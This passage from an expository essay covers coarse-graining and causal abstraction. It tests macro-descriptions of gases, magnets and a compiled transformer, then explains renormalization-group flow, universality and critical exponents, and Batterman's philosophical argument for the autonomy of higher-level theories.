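As expected from physics, the descriptions fail at high density, where the particles constantly interact, and at low temperature, where they clump together. Between these extremes, the van der Waals equation stays accurate up to higher densities than the ideal gas law. The ideal gas law is most accurate at temperatures between 3.25 and 3.75, a range that contains the Boyle temperature, where the effects of attraction and repulsion cancel. The metric can also be used to identify the correct form of the law, since replacing temperature with its square root raises the error to about 0.7.

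Finer comparisons are less certain. In the dilute gas, the van der Waals equation scores better when the models compute pressure, but the ideal gas law scores better when they compute volume (0.040 against 0.052) or temperature (0.028 against 0.044). Each score is based on ten samples.

A more serious limitation is that the simulator already averages over the particles when it measures the gas. It outputs pressure, volume and temperature, and the coarse-graining map passes these numbers on unchanged. Each run starts with particles on a regular lattice and lets them equilibrate. The benchmark does not include the gas whose particles all move left and right, for which the gas law fails. The result therefore supports the gas law for one sensible way of setting the temperature, but the other micro-interventions remain untested.

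One-dimensional heat flow is a better test of coarse-graining. The micro-model has 1,000 randomly moving particles, and the value map sorts them into 50 bins, giving a density profile. To set a profile, the researchers draw random particle positions that fit it, so different micro-states represent the same macro-state. The heat equation passes the test with the correct diffusion coefficient and fails when the coefficient is set to zero.

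The magnet is an Ising model, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Méloux and colleagues wrote a simulator in which the atoms could vibrate and so change how strongly the spins are coupled, but they fixed the vibration at zero. Both levels therefore simulate the same rigid 8 × 8 lattice, and magnetization, like pressure, comes directly from the measurement. Whether the rigid description still holds when the atoms move remains open.

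The transformer is also an easy case. The researchers used a compiler called Tracr to translate a short program into exact weights rather than training the network, so they knew in advance which algorithm it implements. The program takes three numbers from 1 to 5 and counts, for each, how many of the others are smaller. The only variables in the test are the input numbers and output ranks, so a low error confirms that the network computes the right ranks but doesn't show which internal activations could be ignored.

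The faithfulness test scrambles the micro-variables that a macro-description leaves unmapped, but at most two of the ten systems have any. Explanations of trained networks usually cover only a small part of the network, so this is the most important test for them, but the evidence that it works comes mainly from the small artificial models.

The transformer did yield a useful result about how many interventions a test needs. The researchers compiled versions for sequences of up to 15 numbers and tested an explanation that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest, which happens in one case in ℓ for a sequence of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to ℓ, as expected from the error's rarity alone, and network size made no difference. Thirty interventions were enough to detect most of the benchmark's faults. But by the same reasoning,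 a fault that shows up in one intervention in 10,000 would take about 30,000 to find with 95% probability, so a macro-description can pass a long test and still miss a rare behavior.

### An exact case in a computing system

Cellular automata show that exact coarse-graining is possible in systems that compute, even if nobody designed them to have a simpler description. A one-dimensional automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, using a rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. In rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise.

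After two steps of rule 90, each cell depends only on the cells that were two places to its left and right, because its own earlier value reaches it through both neighbours and cancels out. Suppose we divide the row into pairs of adjacent cells and give each pair the value 1 if its cells differ and 0 if they are the same. After two steps, a pair has the value 1 if exactly one of its two neighbouring pairs had the value 1 before. The pairs therefore also follow rule 90, with half as many variables and one update for every two of the original. This holds for every starting row, so someone who intervenes to set the pair values can use any arrangement of cells that produces them. The result does not cover changes made to a cell between the two steps, because the macro-description has no variable for that moment.

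Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, searched for such maps using blocks of two to four cells and found one for 240 of the 256 rules. These include rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, so in general there is no shortcut to predicting its cells. The coarse rule predicts only the blocks, which may be far easier to predict. A system can thus be unpredictable in detail and still have an exact, simple macro-description, although the blocks may not retain what someone wanted to know.

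Coarse-grainings can also be chained, with the output of one as the input of the next. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that a chain of exact transformations is exact. For approximate ones, whether the total error can exceed the sum of the steps' errors depends on how error is measured. Rischel and Weichwald take a model of a room with two air conditioners and remove the influence of one, then the other. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the distance between probability distributions, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39 when both machines are at their highest setting, but the combined error is 1.52. They propose a measure under which the total error is at most the sum of the steps' errors. Méloux and colleagues prove a similar bound for their own measure, using a different distance and assuming that the interventions sampled at the different levels are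 compatible.

### When the map does the work

Israeli and Goldenfeld's maps apply the same rule to every block, and each block contains only a few cells. Without such restrictions, causal abstraction is too easy to satisfy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. As long as a layer's activations still distinguish all the inputs, a sufficiently flexible map can compute any value the algorithm requires from them.

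They also showed this in practice, with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. An untrained model cannot do this, but a flexible enough map supplied the missing ability, and the models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves the task.

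Interpretability researchers usually allow only linear maps, to prevent a contrived map from passing the test. This is sensible if networks represent concepts linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it, and a network that stored something non-linearly would fail unfairly. The causal abstraction error does not rule out contrived maps either, because it evaluates whatever map the researcher supplies. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could pass, though assigning each micro-variable to at most one macro-variable and testing the unmapped ones make this harder. Physicists did not have to search for a map for the gas, because they could measure pressure long before they had a theory of molecules. Researchers who study a trained network have to find the macro-variables and test them on the same system, so they need some reason to trust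 the map besides its passing the test.

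## How the renormalization group works

For phase transitions, physicists can calculate which details stop mattering at large scales instead of guessing a large-scale description and testing it. They use the renormalization group (RG), which repeatedly removes fine detail, rescales what is left, and tracks how the parameters of the description change. If the parameter for some detail shrinks towards zero as these steps are repeated, a large-scale description can omit that detail.

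### The Ising model and one RG step

In the Ising model, the simplified magnet that Méloux and colleagues simulated, each spin on a lattice is either +1 or −1. Two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they agree and +J if they differ. With K = J/kT, the canonical ensemble gives each arrangement of spins a probability proportional to

e^(K × the sum of s_i s_j over all neighbouring pairs).

K is the model's *coupling*, which sets the strength of the interaction. It is small at high temperature, where the spins are nearly independent, and large at low temperature, where neighbouring spins almost always have the same value.

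One RG step replaces this ensemble with an ensemble for fewer variables. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed dividing the lattice into blocks and giving each block a single *block spin*, for example +1 if most of its spins are +1. A simpler method, decimation, keeps some of the spins and removes the rest. In both methods, the probability of each configuration of the new variables is the sum of the probabilities of all the micro-states consistent with it. One then shrinks all distances until the new spacing equals the old one, and finds the coupling K′ that gives an ordinary Ising model the same probabilities. Repeating the step produces a sequence of couplings, the RG flow.

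The RG counterpart of closure is the requirement that the coarser ensemble have the same form as the original, so that the values of a few couplings in the original determine their values in the coarser ensemble. Closure concerns how a system changes over time, whereas an RG step involves no passage of time.

### A chain with every second spin removed

In one dimension the whole calculation takes a few lines. Consider a spin s between neighbours u and w. It contributes the factor e^(Ks(u + w)) to the probability. Adding the terms for s = +1 and s = −1 gives 2 cosh 2K if u and w agree, and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between u and w would give the factors e^(K′) and e^(−K′), whose ratio is e^(2K′). The ratios match if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which one can rewrite as

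tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The result is another Ising chain with half as many spins. It is exact, and no new kinds of interaction appear, as *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) notes. The formula follows from the correlations in a long chain, where tanh K is the correlation between neighbours and its square is the correlation between spins two places apart. Removing the middle spin makes the outer two neighbours without changing how often they agree.

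Starting from K = 1, the flow is:

| Steps | Spacing between remaining spins | K | Correlation length, in current spacings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.23 |

The correlation length is the distance over which correlations fall by a factor of e. It halves at each step because the remaining spins are unchanged but the unit of distance has doubled (Holovatch, 2018, *Introduction to renormalization*).

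At any temperature above zero, tanh K is below 1, so repeated squaring shrinks it towards zero. Distant spins therefore behave like neighbours in a chain with almost no coupling. This rules out an ordered phase, in which most spins would point the same way however long the chain was, and distant spins would stay correlated. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) draws the same conclusion from this formula.

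Cooling the chain only delays the outcome. When K is large, each step lowers it by about 0.35. A chain with K = 5 has a correlation length of about 11,000 spins, so a short piece of it looks magnetized, but after 14 steps K is down to 0.23. Order survives only at zero temperature, where K is infinite, because reversing every spin to the right of some point takes only 2J of energy, however many spins that involves.

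### The critical point in two dimensions

On a square lattice, one can remove every second spin in a chessboard pattern. Each removed spin has four neighbours. Summing over its two values gives 2 cosh 4K if the neighbours all agree, 2 cosh 2K if one differs from the other three, and 2 if they split evenly. A single coupling cannot reproduce all three values, so the exact result has a coupling of ¼ ln cosh 4K between the new nearest neighbours, half as much between spins diagonally across from each other, and a term involving four spins at once. The next step creates more terms. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) describes this proliferation as typical of decimation.

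To continue, one has to drop or combine terms, and the result depends on the choice. Keeping only the nearest-neighbour coupling gives K′ = ¼ ln cosh 4K. This is always smaller than K, so the model, like the chain, would have no ordered phase. But Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly in 1944 and found a transition at K = 0.441. *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) also finds that a single step that neglects the additional terms gives no non-trivial *fixed point*. A non-trivial fixed point is a set of couplings, other than zero or infinity, that an RG step leaves unchanged.

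Humphrey Maris and Kadanoff published a better shortcut for teaching in 1978. It drops the four-spin term but adds the diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour one, giving

K′ = ⅜ ln cosh 4K.

This rule has a fixed point at K = 0.507, which is the critical point. Starting from 0.50, K falls to 0.497, then 0.492, and eventually to zero, where the system is completely disordered. Starting from 0.52, K rises to 0.526, then 0.534, and keeps growing, which takes the system toward complete order. A step at the fixed point leaves the coupling unchanged, yet it must also shorten the correlation length. As Holovatch points out, that is possible only if the correlation length is zero or infinite, and at a critical point it is infinite.

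### Relevant and irrelevant changes

How quickly the flow leaves the fixed point determines measurable quantities. Near K = 0.507, each step multiplies a small deviation by the slope of the rule, which is 1.449. Physicists write this factor as b^y, where b is the factor by which the step increases the spacing. It must be a power of b because two steps with factor b must have the same effect as one step with factor b². Here b is √2, so y = 1.07.

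Now suppose that the temperature differs from its critical value by a small fraction τ. After n steps the deviation has grown to b^(ny)τ. Once it reaches about 1, the system is far from critical, and its correlation length is a few of the current spacings. That happens when b^n is about τ^(−1/y), so the original correlation length must be proportional to

τ^(−1/y).

The power that describes this divergence is a *critical exponent*, ν, and the calculation shows that ν = 1/y. The shortcut gives ν = 0.93 instead of Onsager's exact value of 1, overestimates the critical coupling by 15%, and provides no error estimate. In a finite magnet the correlation length cannot exceed the size of the sample, so a true divergence requires an infinite system.

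With many couplings, the slope becomes a matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of couplings, and a renormalization step multiplies it by a factor b^y, with its own value of y. A change to the system along an eigenvector is *relevant* if y is positive, so that it grows as detail is removed, and *irrelevant* if y is negative, so that it shrinks. The values of y below are for the three-dimensional Ising model and follow from exponents in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) and the review *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*.

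| Change to the system | y | Factor after the spacing doubles once | After it doubles ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 2.48 | 5.6 | 30 million |
| Temperature away from its critical value | 1.59 | 3.0 | 60,000 |
| The irrelevant change that fades most slowly | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.003 |
| Influence of the lattice's preferred directions | −2.02 | 0.25 | 0.0000008 |

Field and temperature are the only relevant changes in the standard model, so an experimenter has to adjust two quantities to reach the critical point. For a fluid, these are pressure and temperature. An irrelevant change can shift the critical temperature but cannot alter the exponents, because its effect has faded by the time the flow reaches the fixed point.

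### Blocks or waves

Decimation and block spins work directly on the lattice. Kenneth Wilson's version of the RG instead describes the magnet as a continuous field φ, the local average magnetization, and treats this field as a sum of waves. Each step sums over the waves with the shortest wavelengths and then rescales distances. Like the lattice methods, it removes the finest detail first, but it sorts detail by wavelength rather than by position.

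Calculations are often easier with waves. The energy of the field could contain any power of φ, but Holovatch explains that in three dimensions powers above the fourth are irrelevant at the critical point, which leaves very few parameters. Wilson and Michael Fisher also found a way to control the approximation. In slightly fewer than four dimensions, the fixed point lies close to a theory without interactions, so they could calculate exponents as a power series in ε = 4 − d, where d is the number of dimensions, and then set ε to 1 for three dimensions.

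*Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model* (2026) uses the longest such series available and obtains a value of ν within 0.11% of the best known value, but the calculated error bars are now so small that they narrowly exclude it.

The best value is ν = 0.62997097, with an uncertainty of 12 in the last two digits. Chang and colleagues obtained it using the conformal bootstrap, which starts from the symmetries expected at the fixed point and rules out exponents inconsistent with them. The method doesn't follow an RG flow, so its close agreement with the series is good evidence for both.

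### Universality

In 1869 Thomas Andrews studied the point, at about 31°C and 73 atmospheres, where liquid and gaseous carbon dioxide become indistinguishable. In 1895 Pierre Curie showed that iron cannot stay magnetized above a certain temperature, and noticed that its magnetization curves resembled the density curves of carbon dioxide. The RG explains such resemblances. Systems with different microscopic make-up start with different couplings, but if all their differences are irrelevant, their couplings flow to the same fixed point and they share its exponents. This is *universality*, and systems that share a fixed point form a universality class.

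The exponents in the table below describe behavior near the critical temperature. The magnetization, or the difference in density between liquid and gas, falls to zero in proportion to the distance from that temperature raised to the power β. The response to a small change in field or pressure diverges as that distance raised to the power −γ. The fluid measurements come from *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, and the magnet measurements come from Belanger's *Experimental Characterization of the Ising Model in Disordered Antiferromagnets*.

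| System | β | γ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid and vapour | 0.327 ± 0.002 | 1.233 ± 0.010 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
| Mixture of fluids | 0.327 ± 0.003 | 1.25 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.02 |
| Iron fluoride, a magnet | 0.325 ± 0.005 | 1.25 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.01 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model | 0.3264 | 1.2371 | 0.6300 |
| Iron fluoride with some iron replaced by zinc | 0.350 ± 0.009 | 1.31 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.01 |
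| Magnet with nearly independent layers | 0.155 ± 0.02 | 1.82 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| Two-dimensional Ising model | 0.125 | 1.75 | 1 |

The first three systems agree with the three-dimensional Ising model, although a fluid has no lattice and no spins. Theories that ignore fluctuations predict β = 0.5 and γ = 1 for all of them, which the data clearly exclude. Some experiments disagree with the Ising model. The same review lists a liquid–vapour experiment with β = 0.341 ± 0.002. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* mentions an experiment on sulphur hexafluoride that found the values predicted without fluctuations, although other experiments on that substance agree with the Ising model.

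Physicists have since built new members of these classes. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing critical phenomena in open quantum systems using atom arrays*, held caesium atoms in place with laser light and used two states of each atom as its spin. Quantum fluctuations act like an extra dimension in this system, so a ring of atoms belongs to the two-dimensional Ising class and a square array to the three-dimensional one. The researchers measured how correlations fall with distance and obtained an exponent of 0.128 ± 0.037 for the ring, where theory gives 0.125, and 0.59 ± 0.09 for the square array, where theory gives 0.518. Simulations suggest that the second value is high because the arrays were at most nine atoms wide.

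A system's universality class depends on a few features, mainly the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the magnetization and the range of the interactions. Magnets whose spins can point in any direction form another class, with ν of about 0.71. But the zinc row in the table shows that an apparently minor change, replacing random iron atoms with non-magnetic zinc, also alters the exponents. According to A. Brooks Harris's criterion, such disorder is irrelevant if the pure system's heat capacity stays finite at the critical point, but the heat capacity of the three-dimensional Ising model diverges there. The RG therefore justifies ignoring only those micro-level details that don't affect large-scale behavior, and it identifies which ones they are. Robert Batterman bases an argument for the autonomy of higher-level theories on this.

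Universality has also not been fully proved. Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, proved that the critical exponent ν lies between 0.565 and 0.690 for every theory that meets certain conditions, which physicists expect the Ising critical point to satisfy. Nobody has proved that only one theory meets these conditions, and Reehorst notes that the belief that only one does is itself based on RG universality.

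### What the method presupposes

These results require a notion of scale, which determines what to remove first. On a lattice, scale is distance. If one instead removed a random half of the spins in the chain, the remaining spins would be separated by gaps of different lengths. Each gap would have its own coupling, so a single coupling would no longer describe the chain.

Interactions must also be mostly local. Freeman Dyson proved in 1969 that an Ising chain can have an ordered phase above zero temperature if every spin interacts with every other and the interaction weakens slowly enough with distance. The argument from squaring tanh K fails for such a chain because removing a spin affects the couplings between all the others. RG steps usually create some longer-range interactions even in a local system, as on the square lattice. The method works only if these stay weak at large scales.

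Rescaling has to restore the original form of the description, at least approximately. Otherwise each step produces a new kind of model, and there is no flow. The chain meets this condition exactly, but the square lattice meets it only after we choose which terms to neglect.

The predictions about exponents hold only near a fixed point, because deriving them requires treating deviations from it as small. In *Crossover behavior in He3 and Xe near their liquid-vapor critical point*, the densities of liquid and gaseous xenon follow the predicted curve only within about 2% (6 degrees) of the critical temperature.

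Greenspan and colleagues include most of these conditions in their agenda for neural networks, but do not claim that networks strictly satisfy them. They expect that researchers will have to discover the right scale, which may combine several existing measures.

### Effective theories away from critical points

Most systems are not near a critical point. Simple descriptions of these systems often work because, when the correlation length is short, blocks much larger than it are nearly independent and their fluctuations average out, as in a dilute gas. The flow then leads to a trivial fixed point such as K = 0.

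More generally, physicists use *effective theories*, which cover only a limited range of scales. Most effects of the omitted processes only change the values of a few measurable parameters. The remaining error depends on the ratio between the scale of the omitted processes and the scale of interest. Enrico Fermi's theory of radioactive decay, for example, omits the W boson, a particle with a mass equivalent to about 80 billion electronvolts. For the decay of a muon, which releases about 0.1 billion electronvolts, the error is of the order of (0.1/80)², or about two parts in a million. Butterfield (2014) argues in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* that this also explains why the theories of particle physics could succeed before anyone knew what happens at much higher energies. The contributions of any further interactions there become negligible at the energies that accelerators can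 reach.

Goldenfeld (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle*, gives examples from ordinary matter. A long, flexible molecule in solution coils up to a size roughly proportional to its length to the power 3/5, provided it is much longer than the units that make it up. The chemistry of the units affects the constant of proportionality but not the power. Another example is the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Physicists can derive them from molecular collisions only at very low density, yet the equations also describe dense liquids very well. An effective theory can thus be reliable well beyond the conditions under which anyone has derived it, although one then has to measure parameters such as the viscosity.

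This kind of justification requires a gap between scales. Turbulent water in a pipe has no such gap, because it contains eddies of every size from the width of the pipe down to the scale at which viscosity stops the motion. Engineers would like equations for the average flow alone, but averaging the Navier–Stokes equations leaves terms that depend on the eddies. Nobody has found a general way to calculate those terms from the average flow, so engineers use approximate models and judge them by their accuracy, the range of flows they cover and how much computation they need.

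## The argument from universality to the autonomy of higher-level theories

Fodor defended the special sciences, but in 1997 he admitted that he had no idea how such varied and complicated micro-level activity produces stable higher-level regularities. Loewer's *Why is there Anything Except Physics* describes a tension behind this puzzle. If physical particles make up everything, and the laws of physics already govern the particles, it is hard to see what irreducible higher-level laws could add.

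Robert Batterman replied in 2000 that physicists had already solved Fodor's puzzle for some systems. He argued that what philosophers call multiple realizability is what physicists call universality, and that the RG explains it. He developed the idea in a 2002 book, *The Devil in the Details*. *Autonomy of Theories* (Batterman, 2017) applies it to fluid mechanics, which predicts the behavior of fluids extremely well without referring to the molecules that make them up.

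### Explaining one case and explaining the pattern

Batterman's argument in *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017) depends on separating two questions. The first is why the bows in a particular rainbow have their spacing and brightness, and the answer may need to mention the sizes and shapes of the raindrops in that shower. The second is why rainbows have the same pattern in every shower, although the drops differ. Batterman argues that answering the first question, even for every rainbow there has ever been, may not answer the second.

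His 2002 book uses the example of a strut that buckles under a load. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that a thin upright rod with pivoting ends buckles when the load reaches

P = π²EI/L²,

where L is the rod's length, I depends on the shape of its cross-section, and E is the stiffness of the material. A round steel rod one metre long and one centimetre thick buckles at about 970 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram person, and an aluminium one at about 340. An engineer could explain why one particular rod gave way by examining its crystal grains and flaws. That would not explain why steel and aluminium obey the same formula, or why a single number, E, is all that the formula needs to know about either metal.

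The physicist Michael Fisher similarly wrote that even if a large enough computer solved the equations of quantum mechanics for a magnet and produced the right critical exponent, we would still not understand why the exponent depends on so few of the magnet's properties.

Batterman makes the same complaint about Sober's defence of reduction, which allows definitions that list many micro-states joined by "or". In *A Middle Way* (2022), a review of Batterman's 2021 book of the same name, Franklin and Robertson share his view that such a list leaves the agreement between the cases looking like pure coincidence. Batterman had already complained in *Reduction and Multiple Realizability* (2014) that the debate over Sober's paper missed the point of multiple realizability.

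### Asymptotic explanation

Batterman's alternative is asymptotic explanation, which shows that changing a system's details makes no difference to its behavior in the limit of some quantity, for example as the number of parts grows without bound.

Adding up random numbers gives a simple example. Suppose a total consists of N independent contributions, each with the same lopsided distribution. Skewness measures lopsidedness and is zero for a symmetric distribution. The skewness of the total is that of one contribution divided by √N, so if each contribution has a skewness of 2, the total of 10,000 contributions has a skewness of 0.02. The other peculiarities of the contributions fade too, and the total approaches a bell curve that depends only on their mean and variance. This explains why very different sources of randomness produce the same curve. As with the energy of a gas, the result can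 fail if the contributions depend on each other or if a few of them dominate.

For magnets, Leo Kadanoff described the corresponding perturbation in 1971, and Batterman takes his definition of universality from there. Start with an Ising model in which only nearest neighbours interact, and let m(h, t) be its magnetization in a field h at a distance t from the critical temperature. Now add an interaction between next-nearest neighbours, with a strength λ relative to the original one. Universality means that close to the critical point the new magnetization is

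a × m(bh, ct),

where a, b and c are constants that depend on λ. The critical temperature may move as well, but the curve keeps its shape. In zero field, for instance, m is proportional to t^β, so the new magnetization is proportional to ac^β t^β. The exponent β has not changed.

Kadanoff took λ to represent any change in the interactions, including one that turns nickel into iron. Some changes, such as letting the spins point in any direction instead of only up or down, do alter the exponents. Batterman concludes that an explanation of universality has to show why critical behavior stays the same under most perturbations, and why it depends on the system's dimension and symmetry. The RG can explain both, because systems whose couplings flow to the same fixed point have the same critical exponents.

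From these works one can reconstruct the following argument:

1. Systems with very different micro-level make-up show the same large-scale behavior.
2. Deriving the behavior separately for each system does not explain why they share it.
3. By perturbing the micro-level details and studying a suitable limit, physicists can show that most of the details make no difference to the behavior, and find the few features that do.
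4. Showing this explains why the systems share the behavior.
5. A higher-level theory that includes those few features can therefore account for the behavior without the other details.

Conclusion: the higher-level theory is autonomous from those other details, and the study of perturbations explains why.

The conclusion covers only the behavior and the details that somebody has studied. It is also compatible with reduction, since the premises don't rule out deriving the higher-level theory from the lower-level one. Batterman often goes further and denies that explanations of this kind are bottom-up derivations. One reason is that this kind of fixed point requires an infinite system, which raises its own difficulties.

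### Models that get most of the details wrong

If most details do not matter, a model can misrepresent them and still explain something. *Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) defends this idea with examples from physics and biology.

Their example from physics is the lattice gas, a simplified computer model of a fluid. Identical particles occupy the points of a triangular grid, where each point has six neighbours. At each time step, every particle moves one step in its direction of travel, and simple rules redirect particles that meet. For example, two that collide head-on leave in opposite directions along a line rotated by 60 degrees. The rules preserve the number of particles and their total momentum. Real molecules don't behave like this, but when averaged over many grid points, the particles flow much as the Navier–Stokes equations predict. In a pipe, they move fastest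 in the middle, with the same parabolic velocity profile as a real fluid. An earlier version on a square grid failed because the flow depended on its direction relative to the grid. So the choice of grid matters, even though it might seem the most arbitrary detail in the model.

The biological example is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Imagine a population of 50 males and 100 females that has 200 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average four offspring each and the females two. Parents who produce more sons than usual will therefore have more grandchildren, and if the tendency is heritable, it spreads until the numbers are equal. (If a son takes more resources to raise than a daughter, natural selection instead equalizes the total resources devoted to each sex.) The explanation is the same whether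 chromosomes or nest temperature determines an animal's sex.

Fisher's model supports the claim that an unrealistic model can explain a widespread pattern, but it gives less support to the comparison with the RG. Counting parents is enough to show that the sex-determining mechanism is irrelevant, without removing detail in steps. Exceptions to the equal sex ratio are also easy to understand. In some fig wasps, brothers compete with each other for mates, so extra sons bring their mother few extra grandchildren, and mothers produce mostly daughters.

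### Whether shared features are enough

Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger see nothing unusual in these explanations. Lange argues that a lattice gas explains the behavior of a glass of water because it accurately represents features the two share, such as conservation of momentum. Reutlinger likewise argues that the RG explains why fluids and magnets behave alike by identifying what they have in common, namely their dimension and symmetry. Lange also cites Michael Fisher, who compared a good model to a caricature that emphasizes the most important features.

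Batterman agrees that the systems share these features and that they are the important ones, but he wants to know why they are important. He and Rice therefore ask why the behavior requires the shared features, why the other details do not matter, and why such different systems share the features. Lange doubts that an explanation has to answer all three questions.

The magnets in the previous section support Batterman on the first two questions. Randomly replacing some of the iron atoms in iron fluoride with zinc changes its exponents but not its dimension or symmetry. Someone who explained the exponents by listing those two features could not tell that the list was incomplete. The example is also awkward for Batterman, because he describes dimension and symmetry as the only relevant features apart from being near the critical point.

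The RG partly answers the third question. Reversing every spin in a magnet with no external field leaves its energy unchanged, but a fluid has no such exact symmetry between liquid and gas. Near the critical point the asymmetry becomes irrelevant in the RG sense, so the fluid comes to share the magnet's symmetry at large scales. The RG analysis therefore partly derives this shared feature. However, it does not explain why the fluid and the magnet are both three-dimensional. If Lange and Reutlinger accept that one must show why the shared features suffice, they and Batterman disagree about little of the physics.

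A related dispute is about which version of the RG explains universality. Alexander Franklin has argued that the version based on waves does and the version based on blocks of spins does not. Batterman replies that the wave version assumes what it should explain, because it starts from an energy formula that already omits most microscopic detail and has the right symmetry built in. In his view, only work that starts from the spins themselves can justify that formula. The demand is reasonable, but it can be met only roughly. Block and decimation methods usually create new couplings that physicists have to drop without knowing the size of the error, as in the square lattice example, and the precise exponents come from other methods.

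### Whether the explanation is causal

Batterman also denies that an RG explanation is causal, because it works by discarding causal detail. Reutlinger (2014), in *Why is there Universal Macro Behavior*, agrees that it is not causal but thinks Batterman's argument fails, because ordinary causal explanations also leave out most of the causal detail. For example, we can explain how a brick broke a window without listing the positions of the brick's atoms. Reutlinger argues instead that the explanation is mathematical, in a sense that builds on Lange's work. Causes typically come before their effects, but replacing a magnet's spins with block spins is a step in a calculation and does not change the magnet.

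Other philosophers think it is too early to rule out a causal reading, and experiments offer them some evidence. Fang and colleagues changed the universality class of their caesium atoms by arranging them in a square instead of a ring. Experimenters can therefore sometimes change a system's dimension, with a predictable effect on the exponents. On a view that ties causation to the results of interventions, the exponents' dependence on dimension looks causal, even if the calculation that predicts the effect does not describe a causal process.

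### Why plain averaging fails in a composite

Most materials are nowhere near a critical point, so in *A Middle Way* Batterman turns to ordinary ones. A steel beam looks uniform to the naked eye, but at smaller scales it contains grains, cracks and voids. In homogenization, engineers replace such a patchy material with an imaginary uniform one that behaves the same way at large scales. The obvious method, averaging the properties of the patches, can go badly wrong, as it does for a material made of two kinds of layer.

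Suppose a substance diffuses easily through one kind of layer, with a diffusivity of 1, and slowly through the other, with a diffusivity of 0.01. The layers are equally thick. Along the layers, each half of the material carries its own share of the flow under the same concentration gradient, so the overall diffusivity is the plain average,

(1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505.

Across the layers, the same flow J must pass through each layer in turn. Over one unit of thickness, this requires a concentration difference of J(0.5/1 + 0.5/0.01), or 50.5J. The overall diffusivity is therefore 1/50.5, or about 0.02. The material conducts 25 times better along the layers than across them.

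Other arrangements of equal amounts of the same two materials give values in between. The balls in the table vary in size so they can fill the whole space.

| Arrangement | Overall diffusivity |
|---|---|
| Layers, with flow along them | 0.505 |
| Balls of the slow material, each with a coating of the fast one | 0.407 |
| Chessboard, with flow in the plane of the board | 0.100 |
| Balls of the fast material, each with a coating of the slow one | 0.038 |
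| Layers, with flow across them | 0.020 |

Besides the amount of each material, it matters whether the fast one forms a connected path. Franklin and Robertson describe measuring such structure by throwing darts at a picture of the material. A single dart shows only the proportions, since it hits the fast material half the time in every arrangement. Pairs of darts also show how the materials are arranged. In the layered material, two darts exactly one layer's thickness apart always hit the same material if they line up along the layers, and different ones if they line up across them.

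The sample studied must be much larger than the patches and much smaller than the whole object. Batterman calls this intermediate range the mesoscale. For a compacted metal powder with grains a thousandth of a millimetre wide, a sample a tenth of a millimetre wide may be enough, but an earth dam containing stones many centimetres wide may need a sample tens of metres wide. Batterman regards the quantities that describe the mesoscale as the natural variables for such materials, not merely convenient ones.

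Batterman (2020), in *Multiscale Modeling*, describes this kind of explanation as non-reductive. The word is debatable, because the values in the table follow from the diffusivity of each material and the position of every patch, and a complete micro-state includes both. But the large-scale behavior can't be derived from the properties of the parts and their proportions alone. Franklin and Robertson accept that Batterman has refuted the views that the best method is always to study the components and that the best explanations are always at the lowest level. They doubt that he has refuted more modest forms of reduction.

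Franklin and Robertson make a similar reply about critical points. The RG explanation assumes that the system is self-similar, meaning it looks statistically the same at different magnifications, and Franklin has argued that the forces between molecules explain why. Those forces differ between fluids and magnets, so one could ask again why both lead to self-similarity. Franklin and Robertson answer that self-similarity is common enough that this is much less of a coincidence, and that every explanation has to start somewhere. *Can Multiple Realisation be Explained?* (Franklin, 2019) makes the same argument about electrical conductors. If these arguments work, Batterman is right that higher-level theories are autonomous and that this needs explaining, but lower-level theories can explain it.

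### Conditional irrelevance

Batterman asks how autonomy is possible but, as Franklin and Robertson point out, arguably never defines it. They recommend the definition in Woodward's *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), on which Robertson based the account in the kettle example. Let U be the higher-level variables, L the lower-level variables, and E what we want to explain. L is *conditionally irrelevant* to E, given U, if U and L both make a difference to E but interventions that change L while holding U fixed do not change E.

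The kettle example tested irrelevance with probabilities, whereas Woodward's definition uses interventions, and the two tests can give different results. In the earlier equation Z = W₁ + 3W₂, W₁ and W₂ are equal unless someone intervenes, so W₁ is irrelevant by the probability test once the mean is known. W₁ is still relevant by Woodward's test, because an intervention can change W₁ and Z without changing the mean.

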